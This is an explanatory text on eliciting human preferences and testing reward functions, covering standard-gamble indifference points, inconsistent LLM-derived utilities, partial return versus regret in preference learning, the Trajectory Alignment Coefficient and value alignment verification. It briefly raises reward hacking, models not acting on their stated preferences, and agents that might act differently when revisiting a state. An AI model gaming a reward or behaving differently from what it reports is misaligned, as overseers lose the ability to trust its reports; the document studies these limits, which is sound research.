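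Wording affects people's valuations too. *Parents of healthy children assign lower quality of life measure to scenarios* reports a randomised experiment in which parents used the standard gamble to value descriptions of an illness. They gave lower values when the description used the term "cancer" than when it used "a serious illness", although the rest of the text was identical.

### Indifference or no answer?

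Forcing a model to choose can also create an indifference point where there is none. When Mazeika and colleagues asked GPT-4o to choose between $3,000 and a car, it always picked whichever was option A. It picked the car over $1,000, and $10,000 over the car. They conclude that always answering A indicates indifference, and they count such cases as 50–50. Their evidence is that utilities fitted this way predict other choices better.

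But if GPT-4o also answers A at $2,500 and $4,000, it has a preferential gap like the one between pistachio and mint ice cream, and no single sum of money is equal in value to the car. *Mind the Gap* (2026) suggests such cases are common. When it let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" to questions about their values, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time.

Developers can check whether a model's prices are consistent with each other, as with the two gambles. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave models a description of a user's preferences and asked about flights, apartments and hotels. They asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one item would have to change to make the user indifferent between two. Suppose a model's answers are that the user would pay up to $200 for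 one hotel room and $260 for another, and both cost $150. A $60 rise in the second room's price should then make the user indifferent. If the model's answer is $30, no utility function fits all three answers.

Across six models, Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies, especially between the two kinds of question. Averaging repeated answers removes random noise but not these inconsistencies. A developer who builds a utility function from only one kind of question would never notice the conflicts between the two kinds. The test assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item they buy, which is reasonable for hotel rooms.

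Even consistent answers may not predict what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the utility measurements on seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts, promising that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won a competition. Judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 77% of the time. An exchange rate inferred from A-or-B answers is therefore weak evidence about how a model will trade lives or money in its work, and developers would need to directly test the choices they care about.

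### Very small risks and refused prices

People's stated indifference points are least reliable for very small risks, where safety designers need them most. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* describes software that showed the risk of death by blackening some of 100 faces on a screen, in steps of 1%. If every 10-kilometre car trip carried a 1% risk of a crash, there would be a crash about every 1,000 kilometres. A limit of one crash per million kilometres is a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per trip, which such a display cannot show and few people can picture. Stating the limit as a distance helps, because respondents can compare it with how far they or their relatives have driven without an accident.

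Interviewers can also split a large comparison into smaller ones. In *Population-based utility scores for HPV infection and oropharyngeal squamous cell carcinoma*, participants compared temporary conditions with early throat cancer, and then compared early throat cancer with death. Suppose someone thinks arriving late is as bad as a 1% risk of a broken arm, and a broken arm is as bad as a 1% risk of death. Arriving late is then as bad as a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. But errors multiply, so someone who answers 2% instead of 1% to both questions ends up with four times the risk.

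Some respondents don't understand the task at all. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* cites a study that judged a postal version unworkable because so many patients had trouble with it. An interviewer can explain the gamble and repeat the question, which makes such misunderstandings easier to spot, but interviews cost more.

Other people understand the question but refuse to accept any trade-off. A patient who would accept no risk of death to avoid a sore throat has an indifference point of 100%. Taken literally, this gives a sore throat the same utility as full health, so preventing one would be worth nothing. If the patient means that death is infinitely bad, the system should give up everything else for the slightest reduction in the risk of death. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty with absolute moral rules, which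 a utility function can express only with infinite values. The patient may also have no view about how death and a sore throat compare.

In these cases, an interviewer could ask for a range instead of a point, with one chance of success at which the patient would certainly take the gamble and another at which they would certainly refuse it. If a patient would take the health assistant's gamble at 95% and refuse it at 75%, the designer can rule out prevention, because the whole range is above 67%. If the range is 50% to 90%, the answers don't settle the question, and the designer has to choose a number and defend it.

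## Checking a reward function against people's rankings

People who can't say how much risk they would accept can often still say which of two results is better, so their rankings provide a simple test of a reward function. People rank some trajectories from best to worst, a program ranks the same trajectories by their return, and the developer compares the two orders. If the orders differ, the reward function may be wrong, or the people may have ranked the trajectories by something other than return.

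### Good outcomes and good decisions

Suppose both payoffs in the serious column of the health assistant's table are 50 points lower, so that a seriously ill patient in hospital scores −50. In one transcript, the assistant sends a seriously ill patient to hospital. In another, it sends a patient with a harmless illness to hospital, which scores −5. The second transcript has the higher return, but only the first contains the right advice, so a doctor asked which transcript is better could reasonably choose either.

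Short clips have a further problem, because they can also end in different states. Most methods that learn reward functions from such clips assume that people go by *partial return*, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people go by *regret* instead, meaning how far the actions in the clip fall short of the best available ones. Let V*(s) be the return that a system can expect from state s if it acts optimally. With no discounting and no randomness in the environment,

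regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V*(last state)].

Their example has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car starts out safe and speeds towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the other, the car is already in danger but swerves and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the reward is −2 for a scrape and −50 for a crash, and a safe car's expected reward for the rest of its trip is 10.

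| Clip | Value at the start | Rewards in the clip | Value at the end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drives at the wall | 10 | 0 | −50 | 60 |
| Escapes with a scrape | 8 | −2 | 10 | 0 |

Partial return favours the car that is about to crash, and regret favours the one that escaped.

When results depend on chance, regret is the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the steps, where Q*(s, a) is the value of the action taken. Defined this way, regret isn't affected by luck. For example, buying a lottery ticket that happens to win has a high partial return, but it still has positive regret if the ticket was a bad bet.

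The two models also imply different comparisons across states. For the delivery van, closing at the depot has a regret of 4 and turning back on the road has a regret of 6.4. Potential shaping leaves these regrets unchanged. Someone who ranks clips by regret therefore reveals which mistake is worse, which is a difference comparison, but not whether it is better to be on the road than at the depot.

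### What the rankings can determine

Knox and colleagues proved that if people rank clips of equal length by regret, a developer with unlimited comparisons can always recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. A clip has zero regret only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show which actions are best in each state.

Partial return offers no such guarantee. Suppose a safe action scores 0, and a risky one has an even chance of winning r or losing 10. The risky action is better only if r is above 10, but people who make no errors will rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss third for any positive r. Adding a constant to every reward also leaves the rankings unchanged, because clips of equal length gain the same amount, but it can stop the delivery van from ever delivering.

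The guarantee for regret is also limited, because it covers only optimal behaviour in the environment the clips came from. Reward functions that lead to the same optimal behaviour there can lead to different behaviour in other conditions, such as snow.

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught participants a delivery game with known payoffs and asked them to compare short clips. They analysed 1,812 choices by 50 people. The regret model had a prediction error (cross-entropy loss) of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of about 57%, and partial return gave it 54%. Both models predicted individual choices poorly, but reward functions fitted under the regret model produced near-optimal driving more often when datasets were small. Both models did well with large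 datasets.

### The question changes the ranking

Later experiments support regret as a description of how people rank unprompted, but they also show that people's rankings depend on what they are asked. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues trained some people to follow partial return in one game and then tested them in another. The training worked, but untrained people followed regret more closely than the trained group followed partial return.

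In another experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the wording of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but the change was not statistically significant.

A third version of the game included tunnels with random exits, so that good decisions could turn out badly. The researchers asked people "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider the rewards and where the vehicle ended up. Instead, their answers shifted significantly towards regret. Developers therefore need to test their wording.

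The regret model also assumes that people know the best action. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. A person may prefer the clip in which the robot moves to the left edge, because they wrongly believe that the edge leads round to the treasure on the right. A program that assumes the person ranks by regret and has correct beliefs will infer that the left edge is itself valuable.

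Their alternative, *bootstrapped return*, adds the person's own estimate of future rewards to the rewards in the clip. The program learns the estimate and the reward function together, so it can attribute the choice to a mistaken belief. They prove that this method recovers a reward function matching the person's preferences if two axioms hold. One requires the person to believe that the events in a clip affect what happens later only temporarily, which is hard to reconcile with a fatal crash.

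*SP3O* (2026) uses a model between partial return and regret. The model includes future rewards, but it assumes only that people understand how the policy they are watching will continue, not what the best policy would do.

Developers can avoid much of this by showing people whole trajectories. If two trajectories start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no chance, partial return and regret rank them the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole trajectories for this reason, but acknowledges that this makes it harder to tell which step made one of them better. The choice between partial return and regret matters more for agents that take many steps than for language models that give a single response, where the two mostly coincide.

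### A score for agreement

Once the two rankings answer the same question, a developer can measure how well they agree. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient*:

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward function, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for exactly opposite rankings.

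Their example uses the driving rewards from the indifference-point audit: 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. It adds a fourth option, a car that crashes on one trip in ten, with an expected return of 4. A person would probably rank success first, then staying parked, then the risky car, then the crash. The reward function ranks the risky car above staying parked. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

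Raising the crash penalty corrects the ranking, but the coefficient soon stops registering the change:

| Reward for a crash | Expected return of the risky car | TAC | Crash rate at which driving ties with parking (10-kilometre trips) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 | One per 55 km |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 | One per 95 km |
| −100 | −1 | 1 | One per 105 km |
| −1,000,000 | −99,991 | 1 | One per 1,000,005 km |

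A reward function that rates a crash every 110 kilometres as acceptable gets a perfect score, because the list contains only one gamble. Adding cars with lower crash rates to the list would narrow the range of crash penalties that match people's rankings.

Potential shaping doesn't affect the coefficient if the trajectories in each pair start in the same state, or if their starting states are drawn from the same distribution. Shaping takes the same amount off every full trajectory from a given state, so it can't reorder them. It can reorder trajectories that start in different states, as it did when it made starting on the road look worse for the van than starting at the depot. Muslimani and colleagues prove that a shared distribution of starting states is necessary as well as sufficient. But the developer can't learn from such pairs whether it is better to start on the road or at the depot.

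### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people who had experience with reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid game in which an agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between pairs of reward functions, sometimes with the coefficient and sometimes without it.

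Participants picked the function that trained better agents 93% of the time with the coefficient, compared with 65% without it. The paper reports this as a 41% increase in successful selection. It also reports that perceived workload fell 1.5-fold and that 82% of participants preferred having the coefficient.

This is good evidence that a summary score is easier to use than a table of rewards, but the conditions were favourable. The "expert" ranking came from the game's own performance measure, so it contained no human errors. In 11 of the 12 pairs of reward functions, one function produced agents that almost never ate. The time savings also didn't account for the work of producing a ranking.

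In a sequel with a harder task, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners chose eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of clips. All participants could see the return of each trajectory under their current weights, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained with these six participants' final reward functions landed on the target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The six participants' perceived workload was also 30% lower. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but with groups this small its size is very uncertain.

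Tuning was still slow, as participants with the coefficient changed their weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore also trained reward models to maximise the coefficient directly. It jumps when two trajectories swap places in the ranking, which makes it hard to train on, so their training version, *Soft-TAC*, replaces each jump with a smooth curve. The curve flattens when the model's scores strongly contradict the label on a pair, which limits the influence of mistaken labels, whereas the usual Bradley–Terry training keeps adjusting the model strongly to fit such pairs.

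In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, this difference produced a weight of 7.0 on progress along the track, compared with 0.5 for the usual method, and reduced the average lap time from 278 seconds to 271. On three simpler tasks, Soft-TAC's advantage was not statistically significant. In the idealised form of Soft-TAC, with error-free labels, all reward functions that rank every pair correctly are equally good. In the driving example, these include every reward function with a crash penalty above 90.

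### Can people read the numbers themselves?

People can rank trajectories without understanding the reward function, but some may understand it better than designers assume. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to direct robots in three simple tasks, such as moving a suitcase. Participants watched a behaviour and then specified it both as a goal, which was a list of facts that should be true at the end, and as a reward function, which was a table of points for taking particular actions when particular facts were true.

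In the main study, 15 participants got 47% of the reward functions right but only 18% of the goals. Many people listed temporary facts as goals, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. Five more participants saw new videos that highlighted which facts became false, and they got 73% of goals and 67% of reward functions right. Another 15 people did the reverse task, choosing which of three videos matched a specification. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards.

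Participants still preferred goals. Writing a reward function took them an average of 149 seconds, against 82 for a goal, and they rated it more demanding. The tasks had only six or seven facts and involved no randomness. Participants could succeed by making the intended behaviour score highest, without deciding how much worse one failure was than another, so the results don't show that non-experts could set a crash penalty.

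### When a few questions are enough

A developer may need only a yes-or-no answer rather than a score. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) look for the shortest test that can establish whether an agent is aligned with a person. They call an agent aligned if, from every state, its expected return under the person's reward function is within a chosen margin of the best possible.

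Short tests can work if the agent chooses the best actions under some reward function of its own, and that function is a weighted sum of features that the tester also knows. Each answer then rules out some of the possible weights.

For example, a car's reward function assigns 1 to arriving, 0 to staying parked and −c to crashing, and the car can use only two roads. A trip has a 1% chance of a crash on the safe road and a 20% chance on the dangerous one. The tester wants the car to take the safe road, but to stay parked rather than take the dangerous one.

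- It prefers the safe road to parking only if 0.99 − 0.01c > 0, so c is below 99.
- It prefers parking to the dangerous road only if 0.8 − 0.2c < 0, so c is above 4.

Two correct answers verify the car completely, because every penalty between 4 and 99 leads to the same choices on these roads. But if a third road with a 5% chance of a crash opens, the car will use it if its penalty is below 19 but not if it is higher.

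In a grid world with land, water and a destination, Brown and colleagues also needed only two questions. In a driving simulator, one test distinguished aligned from misaligned reward functions with perfect accuracy, using six questions selected from 100 comparisons made by a simulated person. A pilot test based on a real person's comparisons was 72% accurate.

They also prove that two environments can be enough to approximately verify an agent in every environment with the same states and reward function. The tester must be able to construct any environment and inspect the agent's whole policy in it, which is possible only in theory. A tester who can only watch individual actions can never be certain, because the agent might act differently the next time it reaches the same state. Asking the agent about its preferences avoids this difficulty only if its answers match what it does. The language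 models that Zhou and Ackerman tested did not put more effort into the outcomes they said they preferred.

### What a pass leaves open

The coefficient covers only the trajectories on the list. In the hunger game, scores from 12 trajectories had an average correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, but that game has few states. Muslimani and colleagues recommend including very different behaviours, for instance by taking trajectories from partly trained agents with different reward functions. A more capable agent may still reach a state that none of those agents did.

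Raters may also share a mistake, in which case their agreement doesn't show that their rankings are right. *Expectation Alignment*, by Mechergui and Sreedharan, gives the example of a supervisor who wants a robot to reach a safe state but is confused about which of two switches leads there. The reward function gives points for pressing a switch, and any function that satisfies the supervisor will send the robot to the unsafe state. If all the raters share the supervisor's belief and see only which switch the robot presses, the harmful function gets a perfect score. Showing them where the robot ends up would expose the mistake.

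Finally, the list may not compare outcomes across different kinds of state. If doctors rank the health assistant's advice separately for each known diagnosis, their rankings will fit both the original table and the version with a doubled serious column. To distinguish the two tables, the developer could describe 100 patients with the same symptoms, four of whom are seriously ill, and ask the doctors whether it is better to send all of them to hospital or tell all of them to rest. Rest scores higher in the original table, but hospital scores higher once the serious column is doubled.
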